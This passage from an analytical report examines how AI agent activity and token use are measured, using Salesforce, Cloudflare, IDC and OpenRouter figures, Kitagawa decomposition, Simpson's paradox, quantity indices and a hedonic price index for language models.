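| January 2026 | 0.77 billion | 1.6-fold |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 2.1-fold |
| July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 2.0-fold |
| October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 2.3-fold as published |

The April figure comes from Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, and the July figure from the quarterly results in Salesforce (2026). By the last quarter, Salesforce (2026) had widened the count to include two more products, Fin and Qualified, so the apparent acceleration in that quarter is not measured on a consistent basis. According to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), the company compared the 7.2 billion with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. If that period is the previous quarter, growth on the same basis slowed to 1.8-fold.

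The cumulative totals support this reading. Salesforce reported 7.0 billion units to date in July and 15.2 billion in October. Subtracting the last quarter's 7.2 billion from the October total leaves 8.0 billion, so the wider definition added about 1.0 billion units to earlier periods. Restating the July quarter from 3.2 to 4 billion would account for 0.8 billion of that.

The company also counts calls from outside agents that connect to its software. Weekly calls to its MCP servers grew more than sixfold in the October quarter. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reported a sixfold rise one quarter earlier, but that figure also included command-line calls. Without a starting level, we can't use either growth rate to calculate a total.

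### Bots and agents on the web

Web traffic is another measure of what agents do. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) that "agent traffic" had passed a threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. But most of these bots aren't agents working for a user. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, 52% of requests were to collect training data for AI models, and over 36% came from crawlers with mixed purposes. Search engines and agents visiting pages at a user's request made up at most the remaining 12%, though the mixed group may also include some agent use.

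Bots may have already passed the 50% threshold in 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages in early June, and that people made 43.5% in 2025, which puts the non-human share that year at 56.5%. If the two figures use the same definition, the bot share has hardly changed since 2025.

Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) has the closest measure of agent activity, a category called "user action" for bots that open pages as part of a task a user has given them. It reports that requests in this category grew more than 15-fold during 2025. They started from a small base, because all AI bots other than Google's main crawler made only 4.2% of page requests that year. The category can also miss agents, since an agent that controls an ordinary browser may look like a person, and one that connects to a service through an API doesn't request a web page.

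### IDC's forecast for 2029

The market research firm IDC has published a forecast for the whole world. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025) predicts over a billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025. It expects them to carry out 217 billion actions and consume 3.7 "TeraTokens/Calls" a day. "Tera" means a trillion, so this is 3.7 trillion tokens or calls. Dividing these figures gives

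217 billion actions ÷ 1 billion agents = 217 actions per agent per day,

3.7 trillion ÷ 217 billion ≈ 17 tokens or calls per action.

The first result is plausible. An agent working around the clock would act about once every seven minutes, much less often than the busy research agents at Anthropic.

Seventeen tokens per action is implausible because it is only about a dozen words, too few for the instructions, a tool description and the call itself. By the end of January 2026, Salesforce (2026) had processed over 19 trillion tokens and delivered 2.4 billion work units, or about 7,900 tokens per unit. At that rate, 217 billion actions a day would take 1,700 trillion tokens, over 400 times IDC's figure. Google alone was processing about 103 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, 28 times what IDC expects for all the world's agents in 2029. Google's total includes much that isn't agent use, but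 a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in what the two figures cover.

The forecast's cost figure provides another test. IDC expects delivering the tokens to cost over $68 billion a year. If the unit is tokens, that comes to

$68 billion ÷ (3.7 trillion × 365) ≈ $50 per million tokens.

At this cost, Google's May volume would come to about $160 billion a month, or $1.9 trillion a year, far more than any company spends.

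The figures fit together better if the unit is calls to a model. Assuming 1,000 tokens per call, an action would take 17,000 tokens, and a million tokens would cost about five cents. But IDC describes the $68 billion as the cost of delivering tokens, and "Tokens/Calls" could also mean a sum of the two, which would have no clear meaning. The 3.7 trillion therefore can't be used as a token forecast until IDC explains the unit.

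IDC's forecast of 217 billion actions a day isn't based on that unit, but its announcement doesn't define an action either. For scale, Salesforce's 7.2 billion units in the October quarter equal about 78 million a day, and the forecast is nearly 2,800 times that.

### From actions to effects and risk

Action counts track effects on the world more closely than token counts do. A model can produce a million tokens of reasoning without affecting anyone, but making a payment or sending an email affects someone outside the system. Many actions also leave records that outsiders can check, such as a bank statement or a project's edit history.

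This advantage mostly applies to the two narrower definitions. A count of all tool calls has much the same weakness as a token total, because most calls may only read data, and redesigning a tool can change the number. Completed tasks are the closest to real effects but the hardest to count, since someone has to decide what a task is and whether the agent finished it. Even at this level, some apparent effects aren't real. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real or simulated, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

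Risk depends even more on the kind of action. One simple way to express this is

expected harm = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of actions of kind i, pᵢ the chance that one goes wrong, and hᵢ the average harm if it does. Suppose agents make a million file edits and 1,000 payments a day, and 1% of each go wrong (invented figures). If undoing a bad edit costs $1 and a bad payment loses $5,000, the edits cause $10,000 of harm and the payments $50,000. Doubling the edits would nearly double the number of actions but raise the harm by only a sixth. Doubling the payments would raise the number of actions by 0.1% and the harm by five-sixths.

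The shift from reading to acting in AISI's data is therefore only a rough guide to risk. Editing a file and transferring cryptocurrency both count as actions, but a programmer can usually restore the file. Anthropic's figure for the share of calls that are irreversible, 0.8%, is a better guide. At that rate, a provider that handled a billion calls a day would still handle eight million irreversible ones.

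The formula also leaves out timing. AISI describes a possible "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once and a bank runs short of cash. The same withdrawals might do no damage if the agents spread them over a month, but the monthly total would be identical. AISI considers such risks mostly theoretical so far. Detecting them would require data on when agents act and how often they act together.

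## How a changing mix of models moves the totals

Measures of total AI use can change because people switch to a different kind of AI, even if they make the same number of requests. If office workers give agents the jobs they used to give a chatbot, the number of tokens jumps. The number of agents can also grow while the total stays flat, and the average request can use more tokens even as every kind of AI uses fewer per request. A method from demography separates these effects, but it needs more detailed data than most companies publish.

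### Scale, mix and intensity

Suppose that models receive N requests in a month, and that the requests fall into several kinds, such as chat and agentic work. Let sᵢ be the share of requests that belong to kind i, and aᵢ the intensity of that kind, here its average number of tokens per request. The token total is

T = N × (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …) = N Σ sᵢaᵢ.

The sum Σ sᵢaᵢ is the average number of tokens per request, A. The total can rise because there are more requests (scale), because a larger share of requests are of kinds that use more tokens (mix), or because requests of a given kind come to use more tokens (intensity).

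Demographers have long had the same problem. One city can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age are more likely to die there. In *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955), Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide such a difference between the two causes. For tokens, her method divides the change in the average from A₀ to A₁ into

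mix effect = Σ (change in sᵢ) × (mean of old and new aᵢ)

intensity effect = Σ (change in aᵢ) × (mean of old and new sᵢ).

The two effects add up exactly to A₁ − A₀. The method is symmetric, so swapping the two periods reverses the signs of the effects but doesn't change their sizes. If we used only the old intensities and shares, the effects would not add up to the total change, because part of it comes from shares and intensities changing together. Kitagawa's method gives half of this part to each effect. This split is a convention and isn't evidence of what caused the change.

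The number of requests fits in the same way:

T₁ − T₀ = (N₁ − N₀) × (A₀ + A₁)/2 + (A₁ − A₀) × (N₀ + N₁)/2.

The term with N₁ − N₀ is the scale effect. The other term contains the mix and intensity effects, measured in tokens per request and multiplied by the mean number of requests to give tokens.

### Three cases with 100 requests

Each of the following cases starts from the same 100 requests (all figures are invented). People send 95 chat requests that use 1,000 tokens each and five agentic requests that use 20,000 each. One agentic request covers an agent's whole run. The total is 195,000 tokens. Agents receive 5% of the requests but use 51% of the tokens.

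| | Start | Distortion | Concealment | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat requests | 95 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Agentic requests | 5 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Tokens per chat request | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Tokens per agentic request | 20,000 | 20,000 | 6,667 | 18,000 |
| Total tokens | 195,000 | 480,000 | 195,000 | 432,000 |
| Average per request | 1,950 | 4,800 | 1,773 | 4,320 |
| Scale effect on the total | | 0 | +18,614 | 0 |
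| Mix effect on the total | | +285,000 | +111,841 | +270,750 |
| Intensity effect on the total | | 0 | −130,455 | −33,750 |

In the distortion case, people give 15 of their chat jobs to agents instead. The token total rises about 2.5-fold, although people make no more requests and neither kind of request uses more tokens. The entire increase is a mix effect. People may still be getting more work out of AI, since an agentic request can accomplish much more than a chat, but the token total doesn't show how much more.

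In the concealment case, the number of agentic runs triples while better software cuts the tokens per run to a third. Fifteen runs use the same 100,000 tokens that five used before. Chat use doesn't change, so the total stays the same. The scale and mix effects together add about 130,000 tokens, and the intensity effect removes the same amount. Anyone who relied on the token total to monitor agents would miss that the number of runs had tripled.

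In the reversal case, both kinds of request become 10% leaner, but the average request more than doubles, from 1,950 to 4,320 tokens. The agentic share has risen from 5% to 20%, so the mix effect per request is

0.15 × 19,000 − 0.15 × 950 = +2,707.5 tokens,

where 19,000 and 950 are the means of the old and new intensities. The mean shares are 12.5% for agents and 87.5% for chat, so the intensity effect is

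0.125 × (−2,000) + 0.875 × (−100) = −337.5 tokens.

Together they give the increase of 2,370. The mix effect would be 2,850 with the old intensities alone and 2,565 with the new ones, so taking the mean makes only a small difference here. A much smaller shift would also have raised the average, since any agentic share above about 6.1% outweighs the 10% saving.

### Simpson's paradox

The reversal case is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The proportion of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. Italy's overall rate was higher only because a larger share of its cases were in age groups with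 high death rates. In the reversal case, the kinds of request correspond to the age groups and the two periods to the two countries.

A complete reversal can't happen if the shares are the same in both periods, because the average then has to move in the same direction as its parts. It also can't happen if the ranges of the old and new intensities don't overlap, because an average always lies between its lowest and highest part. In the example, the average lies between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens at the start and between 900 and 18,000 at the end. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the average can rise. If agentic requests had used fewer than 1,000 tokens at the end, no change in the mix could have raised the average above its old level.

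Reversals are probably much more common in AI deployment than in the simulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, which suggest a probability of at most about 3%. Those simulations draw their data at random. In AI deployment, one kind of request can use many times as many tokens as another, and the mix has been moving steadily towards the larger kind.

### The mix on OpenRouter up to late 2025

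The most detailed public data on the mix of models come from the routing service OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Three of its five authors work for OpenRouter and two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the study is not independent of the industry whose growth it measures.

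The researchers worked from metadata, which shows the model, time and number of tokens for each request, and whether the model called a tool. They never saw the text of a request. To find out what people use the models for, OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from users who had agreed to this in exchange for a discount. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in a long agentic request may contain only the developer's standard instructions.

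| Measure | Earlier level | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that reasoning models process | Negligible | Over 50% |
| Share of tokens for programming | About 11% | Over 50% |
| Average prompt (input) | About 1,500 tokens | Over 6,000 tokens |
| Average completion (output) | About 150 tokens | About 400 tokens |

The average request therefore grew from about 1,650 to 6,400 tokens, or 3.9-fold. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of just over 5,400 for late 2025, so the exact increase is uncertain. The growth combines a change in the mix of requests with an increase in tokens per request of a given kind. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of it to programming. They report that programming requests often exceed 20,000 input tokens, while prompt lengths in other categories have stayed relatively flat.

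The published averages don't fully support this explanation. If all the earlier figures referred to the same moment, requests other than programming would have contributed 89% of 1,650 tokens, or about 1,470 tokens averaged over all requests. At the end they contributed half of 6,400, or 3,200. Programming almost certainly became a larger share of requests, so the average length of other requests must have more than doubled rather than stayed flat.

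The contradiction probably arises because the series start at different times. The paper's chart of prompt lengths begins in early 2024, but consistent category labels have existed only since May 2025, so much of the growth in length may have happened before it could be assigned to a category. The 11% figure for programming is also hard to interpret, because the paper dates it to "early 2025", before consistent labels existed.

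A full decomposition would require the number of requests and the average tokens per request for each category, at the start and the end. The study instead publishes shares of tokens, which can differ greatly from shares of requests. It reports that programming requests are three to four times as long as general ones. At that ratio, if programming used half of all tokens, it would account for only 20–25% of requests. The study describes the programming figure as a share of tokens in one place and a share of queries in another, although its numbers seem to refer to tokens.

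Even with complete data, the method would not show what caused the changes it measures. In the concealment case, higher efficiency might itself have caused the shift in the mix, if people started more agents because each run had become cheaper. Aubakirova and colleagues find that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But they compare different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so the finding is weak evidence of what happens when the same model becomes cheaper.

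### Agents take over the token total

Newer OpenRouter data show a much larger shift. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records for *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, a study of how agents affect hiring. They count tokens as agentic if the model's response ended in a tool call. The column for other tokens below is their totals minus their agentic tokens.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic | Other | Agentic share |
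|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.23 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 0.3% |
| August 2025 | 14.97 | 1.30 | 13.67 | 8.7% |
| December 2025 | 26.01 | 5.60 | 20.41 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.23 | 49.19 | 42.04 | 53.9% |
| August 2026 | 379.83 | 268.85 | 110.98 | 70.8% |

The agentic share of tokens reached 76.8% in September 2026. In the year to August, agentic tokens grew about 200-fold and other tokens grew eightfold. Total tokens grew 25-fold, with agentic tokens accounting for 73% of the increase. The total is therefore a poor guide to how fast either kind of use is growing.

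The definition misclassifies some tokens. An agent's final answer usually doesn't end in a tool call, so it counts as ordinary use. A chatbot response that involves a single weather lookup counts as agentic.

Borri and colleagues also report a classification of about 0.1% of requests by task, for 14 June to 11 October 2026.

| Task type | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Tokens per request |
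|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 13.7% | 33.3% | 48,282 |
| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 61,007 |
| Data extraction and transformation | 18.8% | 6.4% | 6,783 |
| Other | 56.7% | 27.1% | 9,477 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 19,838 |

This table has both the shares and the intensities that Kitagawa's method requires, but only for one period. A comparable table for the summer of 2025 would make a full decomposition possible. At the intensities in this table, moving one percentage point of all requests from "other" to coding would raise the average by 515 tokens, or 2.6%.

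Without one, we can still make a rough estimate of scale. Between November 2025 and August 2026, OpenRouter's monthly tokens rose 14.3-fold, from 26.56 to 379.83 trillion. If the average request grew from 6,400 to 19,838 tokens, or 3.1-fold, then the number of requests grew

14.3 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 4.6-fold.

Starting from the lower average of 5,400 gives 3.9-fold growth, so requests grew about four- to fivefold if the 2026 sample is representative. Even this overstates how much more often people turned to AI, because OpenRouter counts each call to a model as a request. An agent that takes 20 steps on one instruction adds 20 requests, so part of the growth in requests reflects the shift from chat to agents.

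The two datasets also define agentic use differently. In the classification by task, agent tasks accounted for a third of tokens, while responses that end in a tool call accounted for 64–77% over roughly the same months. Many coding requests probably come from agents that call tools, but the classifier counts them as coding. Adding coding to agent tasks gives 66.5%, which is within that range.

The figures for programming's share of OpenRouter's tokens, over half in late 2025 and a third in 2026, aren't directly comparable. The older classifier had no separate category for agent tasks, so some of what it called programming may now be in that category.

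Open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and 69% in the 2026 sample. These figures leave out models that people run on their own hardware.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter handled only about 2% of the world's tokens, based on roughly 100 trillion a month in May 2026 and a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion. They warn that its users are probably more sophisticated than average and include more developers. The agentic share of tokens worldwide may therefore be far below 70%.

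*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) supports the more general point that requests and tokens can change at different rates. It covers a year of traffic on a platform that runs language models for customers. Daily requests and daily tokens followed similar but not identical trends. The number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before settling at a lower level, and traffic shifted towards chat.

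### Reasoning models and Google's doubling

The intermediate steps that reasoning models generate add directly to a token total, but on OpenRouter this effect is small. The average request in late 2025 used about 6,400 tokens, of which about 400 were the completion, including any reasoning. Removing all reasoning would therefore have cut the total by at most about 6%. The claim that reasoning models account for over half of all tokens is easy to misread, because most of those tokens are input.

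The indirect effect could be much larger, because developers often use reasoning models for coding and agentic work, where the input is long. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's OpenRouter data, which run to April 2026, fit this explanation. Tokens that models reread from a cache and tokens in requests with tool calls each rose to between 40% and 50% of the total, while reasoning tokens rose more slowly.

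A shift to reasoning models is also one proposed cause of the doubling of Google's monthly tokens in mid-2025, from 480 to 980 trillion. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* cites Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which found that the reasoning model Gemini Flash 2.5 uses about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor.

With the formula for the average, we can calculate how large the switch would have had to be. Assume that the number of requests stayed the same, that all requests were equally long, and that none used reasoning at first. If a request uses r times as many tokens after switching to a reasoning model, and a share x of requests switch, the average grows by a factor of

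1 + x(r − 1).

The total grew 2.04-fold. With r = 17, that requires x = 1.04 ÷ 16, so only 6.5% of requests had to switch.

But reasoning adds to the output, not to the user's input. The factor of 17 should therefore apply only to output, so the result depends heavily on what share of Google's total was output before the switch.

| Output as a share of tokens before the switch | Growth in tokens of a request that switches | Share of requests that must switch |
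|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17-fold | 6.5% |
| 50% | 9-fold | 13% |
| 9% (as on OpenRouter at first) | 2.5-fold | 72% |
| 6% (as on OpenRouter in late 2025) | 2-fold | Even all would not be quite enough |

Google doesn't publish the split between input and output. Its Search summaries presumably take web pages as input and are only a few sentences long, so output may well have been a small part of the total. The factor of 17 could also be too high for everyday use if it comes from difficult test questions. Both points make it less likely that reasoning models caused the whole jump. But Google chooses the model behind its own products and could have switched a large share of requests at once.

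A combination of causes is more plausible. If requests had also grown by 20%, the switch required in the third row would fall from 72% to 48%. New products or a change in what Google counts could also have contributed.

A switch to reasoning models would also explain why growth slowed soon afterwards, because switching can't raise the total further once every request uses a reasoning model. But a one-time change in what Google counts would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require Google's monthly requests, input tokens and output tokens for each model.

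### How finely to divide the kinds

Even with those data, we could correctly describe the jump as either a mix effect or an intensity effect, depending on how we group requests. Suppose Google replaced the model behind a product with one that reasons. If we group requests by product, the increase is an intensity effect, because each product's share of requests stays the same and requests to that product use more tokens. It is a mix effect if we group requests by whether the model reasons, because the share of reasoning requests rises while tokens per request stay the same within each group.

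The level of detail matters in the same way. The OpenRouter table above has four broad task types, but the classifier also sorts requests into finer ones. Within "other", classification and tagging takes 5,053 tokens per request and makes up 26.5% of all requests. Conversational replies take 23,743 tokens and make up 2.6%. Imagine that ten percentage points of all requests move from tagging to conversation, while every fine type keeps the same intensity. The average request grows by

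0.10 × (23,743 − 5,053) = 1,869 tokens,

or 9.4%. With the fine types, all of this growth is a mix effect. With the four broad types, none of it is. The share of "other" stays at 56.7%, but its average rises from 9,477 to 12,773 tokens, so the whole increase appears as intensity. An analyst with only the broad table might wrongly conclude that people were writing longer prompts or that models had become less efficient.

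The split between mix and intensity effects depends on how finely requests are grouped into kinds. If all requests belong to one kind, there is no mix effect, and if every request is its own kind, there is no intensity effect because no kind exists in both periods. New models cause the same problem in practice. A model released in June has no tokens-per-request figure for May, so Kitagawa's method has no earlier intensity to use. Grouping models into lasting classes, for example by size or by whether they reason, avoids this, but differences between old and new models in a class then count as changes in intensity.

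The most useful way to divide a total also depends on what it counts. Tokens per request vary a great deal between tasks, so it is more useful to divide a token total by task. Computation per token depends more on model size, so it is more useful to divide a compute total by model size. Aubakirova and colleagues found that among open-weight models on OpenRouter, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones. Suppose all tokens come from a model with 10 billion parameters, and half of them then move to one with 70 billion. At two operations per parameter, the average computation per token rises from 20 to 80 billion operations, while the token total stays the same.

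An analyst can report several levels of detail at once. In the example of tagging and conversation, the analyst can list a mix effect of zero between the four broad types, a mix effect of 1,869 tokens within them, and an intensity effect of zero within the fine types. Readers can then see which part of the result depends on the finer division. OpenRouter could enable this for its own traffic by publishing request and token counts for each fine type in every period, as long as it kept the type definitions the same.

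## Weighting unlike models into one index

Kitagawa's method separates the effect of the mix from the other causes of a change in a token total, but the total still counts a token from a tiny model the same as one from the most capable model. National accountants have a similar problem when they add up an economy's output, because steel and haircuts have no common unit. They use a quantity index, which measures the change in volume between two periods and usually weights each product by its price.

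### Four formulas

The following market has two kinds of token (all figures are invented).

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model tokens | 90 units at $0.10 | 300 units at $0.05 |
| Large-model tokens | 10 units at $10 | 10 units at $8 |

The plain total rises from 100 to 310 units, but all the growth is in small-model tokens, which account for only 8% of spending in the first period.

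Write p₀ and q₀ for a product's price and quantity in the first period, and p₁ and q₁ for those in the second. The Laspeyres index values both periods' quantities at the old prices:

Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ ÷ Σp₀q₀ = (30 + 100) ÷ (9 + 100) = 130 ÷ 109 ≈ 1.19.

The Paasche index values them at the new prices:

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ ÷ Σp₁q₀ = (15 + 80) ÷ (4.5 + 80) = 95 ÷ 84.5 ≈ 1.12.

The Paasche index is lower because small-model tokens, the kind that grew, have become even cheaper relative to large-model ones. This is the usual pattern, since buyers tend to move towards whatever has become relatively cheap. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

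Fisher = √(1.193 × 1.124) ≈ 1.16.

The Törnqvist index multiplies the growth factors of all the products, each raised to the power of the product's average share of spending. Small-model tokens have 8.3% of spending in the first period and 15.8% in the second, an average of 12.0%, so

Törnqvist = (300 ÷ 90)^0.120 × (10 ÷ 10)^0.880 ≈ 1.16.

Economists generally prefer the Fisher or Törnqvist index because both treat the two periods alike. In this market, volume grew by 16% on either index, while the plain total grew by 210%.

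Price weights can also correct for differences between tokens of a single model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical order of prices in which reasoning tokens are the most expensive, followed by visible output, fresh input and heavily discounted cached input. The earlier agent processed 29,000 fresh input, 361,000 cached input and 10,000 output tokens. At assumed prices of $1, $0.10 and $5 per million, cached input makes up 90% of its tokens but only 31% of its bill.

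### Chained indices and new models

Prices and products change so quickly that weights from two years ago may be useless. Statisticians therefore often chain an index, which means calculating it separately for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplying the results. If volume grows by a factor of 1.2 in one year and 1.5 in the next, the chained index grows by a factor of 1.8. Each calculation uses recent prices and can include products that didn't exist at the start of the series.

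Chaining has a drawback. For example, people might use 100 units of a small model every month at $1, while a large model is on sale for one month.

| Month | Price of large model | Units used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 10 |
| 2 | $5 | 30 |
| 3 | $10 | 2 |
| 4 | $10 | 10 |

Users bring jobs forward to month 2, so they have few left in month 3. The monthly Fisher links are 1.83, 0.36 and 1.67, which multiply to 1.11, so the chained index shows 11% growth even though month 4 is identical to month 1. Statisticians call this error chain drift. *The Ottawa Group After 30 Years*, a survey of research on price indices, includes an approach meant to deal with both chain drift and changes in quality.

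New products are a harder problem, because a Laspeyres index can't value a model that had no price in the base period. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of language models on the market rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. An index based in January 2024 therefore couldn't value at least 95% of the later models.

In theory, the missing price is the lowest one at which nobody would have bought the product. Economists have to estimate it from demand, and the estimates can be very uncertain. It is simpler to ignore a new product until it has been on sale for two periods, then include its price changes from that point on. This omits the gain from the product's arrival, which can distort an index for years. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites an estimate that the US price index for telecommunications overstated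 inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it was slow to include mobile phones.

Most improvement in AI comes with new models. Suppose a developer sells a model at $10 per million tokens, then releases one that is twice as good at the same price. If neither price changes afterwards, a price index that tracks each model separately never falls, even though buyers now get twice as much for their money.

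### Spending as an aggregate

Total spending on AI avoids some of these difficulties. It includes a new model as soon as someone pays for it, and it automatically gives an expensive token more weight than a cheap one. But it combines price and quantity. In the first example, spending falls from $109 to $95, or by 13%, while the Fisher index shows that volume rises by 16%. Spending has to be divided by a price index to get volume:

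growth in volume = growth in spending ÷ growth in prices.

The Fisher price index swaps prices and quantities in the formulas above. In the example, it falls to 0.753. Dividing 0.872 by 0.753 gives 1.16, the same as the quantity index.

The average price per token can't be used as the price index. It falls from $1.09 to $0.31 in the example, mostly because small-model tokens make up more of the total. Dividing spending by it gives the plain token count again, which rises 3.1-fold.

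The average price can also hide a fall in prices. Demirer and colleagues found that models matching the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, while the average price people paid per token had stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Measuring the fall requires a quality-adjusted price, which compares the cost of the same capability over time. Price statistics for computers already work this way. The US consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. As Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains, this means that a machine with the same features as a standard 2005 computer would have cost three-quarters less, not that people paid three-quarters less for a computer.

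Revenue is spending as recorded by sellers, and adding it up across companies can count the same money several times. If a customer pays an app $20, the app pays a model developer $8 and the developer pays a cloud company $5, the three companies report $33 in revenue. The customer's $20 is the better measure, and adding up what each company has left after these payments ($12, $3 and $5) gives the same total.

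Revenue also leaves out free use. Korinek and McKelvey avoid this by starting from the electricity that US data centres use for AI. They convert it into hours of work for each type of chip and multiply those hours by the chip's rental price. This gives spending on AI computing of $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025, or growth of more than 140% a year. But they hold the rental price of each chip type constant, so their series is closer to a price-weighted count of chip-hours than to actual spending. If rental prices fell over those years, actual spending grew more slowly than their series.

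Estimates of spending depend heavily on what they cover. Korinek and McKelvey put US revenue from AI services at $164 billion in 2025 by assuming that it equals 1.5 times the cost of the computing used for inference. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on API access to generative AI rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. The $164 billion figure includes consumer services and values free use as if someone had paid for it. It also assumes that half of all AI computing goes to inference, an assumption with little direct evidence behind it.

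### Zhu's price index

Louis Yiven Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested how much a price index depends on how it handles quality. The study uses 21,024 posted API prices for 3,208 text and code models from 86 providers. Most of the prices come from archived copies of price lists, and each combines three parts input and one part output.

To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability value for each of 782 models. No single benchmark would do, because none covers every model and old ones become too easy. The scale assumes that

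ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error,

where s is the share of the maximum score that a model achieves, θ its capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1 and d = 0, a model with θ = 0 should score 50% and one with θ = 1 about 73%. On a harder benchmark with d = 2, the second model should score only 27%. Ten older benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, tie the scale together because both early and recent models have taken them.

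Zhu then compared two kinds of price index. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month, so a new model can't affect it until its second month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index. A hedonic index instead estimates how price depends on quality. Economists have long used this approach for computers, where quality can mean memory or processor speed, and Bajari, Cen and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI*, applied it to clothing sold by Amazon, using product descriptions and images. Zhu's version fits the equation

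ln(price) = α + βθ + δₜ + error,

where β is the price of extra capability and δₜ captures how expensive month t was for a model of given capability. The fall in δₜ over time is the fall in the quality-adjusted price. The main index repeats the calculation over 13-month windows and joins the latest monthly change from each, because the price of capability itself changes.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%. The hedonic index, based on the 496 models with both prices and usable capability estimates, fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. On these figures, the matched-model method missed 86% of the logarithmic decline in the hedonic index.

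The average posted price did not fall at all. The change in the hedonic index equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability, which over this period comes to

+0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year.

In other words, the models on sale became slightly more expensive on average, but they improved so much that capability became cheaper.

The decline came in steps when new models appeared, and half of it happened in February and September 2025. The September step came mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and it disappeared when Zhu removed that month's new releases from the data. In February, the main contributors were DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o3-mini. In each of the three largest steps, models already on sale moved the log index by at most 0.002. A matched-model index largely misses these steps because it compares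 prices only for models sold in both periods. A similar bias had already appeared for microprocessors, whose list prices stopped falling after launch even as better chips came out.

The index changed by +0.05 from January to July 2026, which is too uncertain to show a rise. The annual rate depends on two months in 2025, so it isn't a sound basis for a forecast. Starting the series one month later, after the February step, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

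A change of data source can look like a fall in price. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reported a decline of 0.73 a year through August 2026, but Zhu had taken the August prices from live websites and all earlier prices from archives. The apparent fall in August mostly reflected the different set of listings, since the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median change of zero. The November version therefore uses prices only through July.

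### The distances between models

Benchmark scores give an estimate of capability, and the measured rate of price decline depends on how an index treats the error in that estimate. Zhu's main method draws 20 plausible capability values for each model and averages the results. The draws don't take prices into account, which weakens the measured link between price and capability and makes the decline look slower. A second method, regression calibration, moves the least precise estimates towards the average for models released around the same time. A third treats every estimate as exact. The data don't show which method is right.

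| Treatment of error | All ten anchor benchmarks | Without six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

*Annual fall in the log price per token, with 95% intervals. A negative value means a rise.*

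The second column comes from an audit that Zhu planned in advance. If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, models trained on them will score higher than their real capability warrants. Zhu couldn't test most anchors for this directly because they came out before nearly all the models in the study. Instead, Zhu checked indirectly whether models of equal capability but different release years scored differently on the same benchmark. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way showed such differences. Leaked questions are a plausible cause, though models from different years also differ in other ways.

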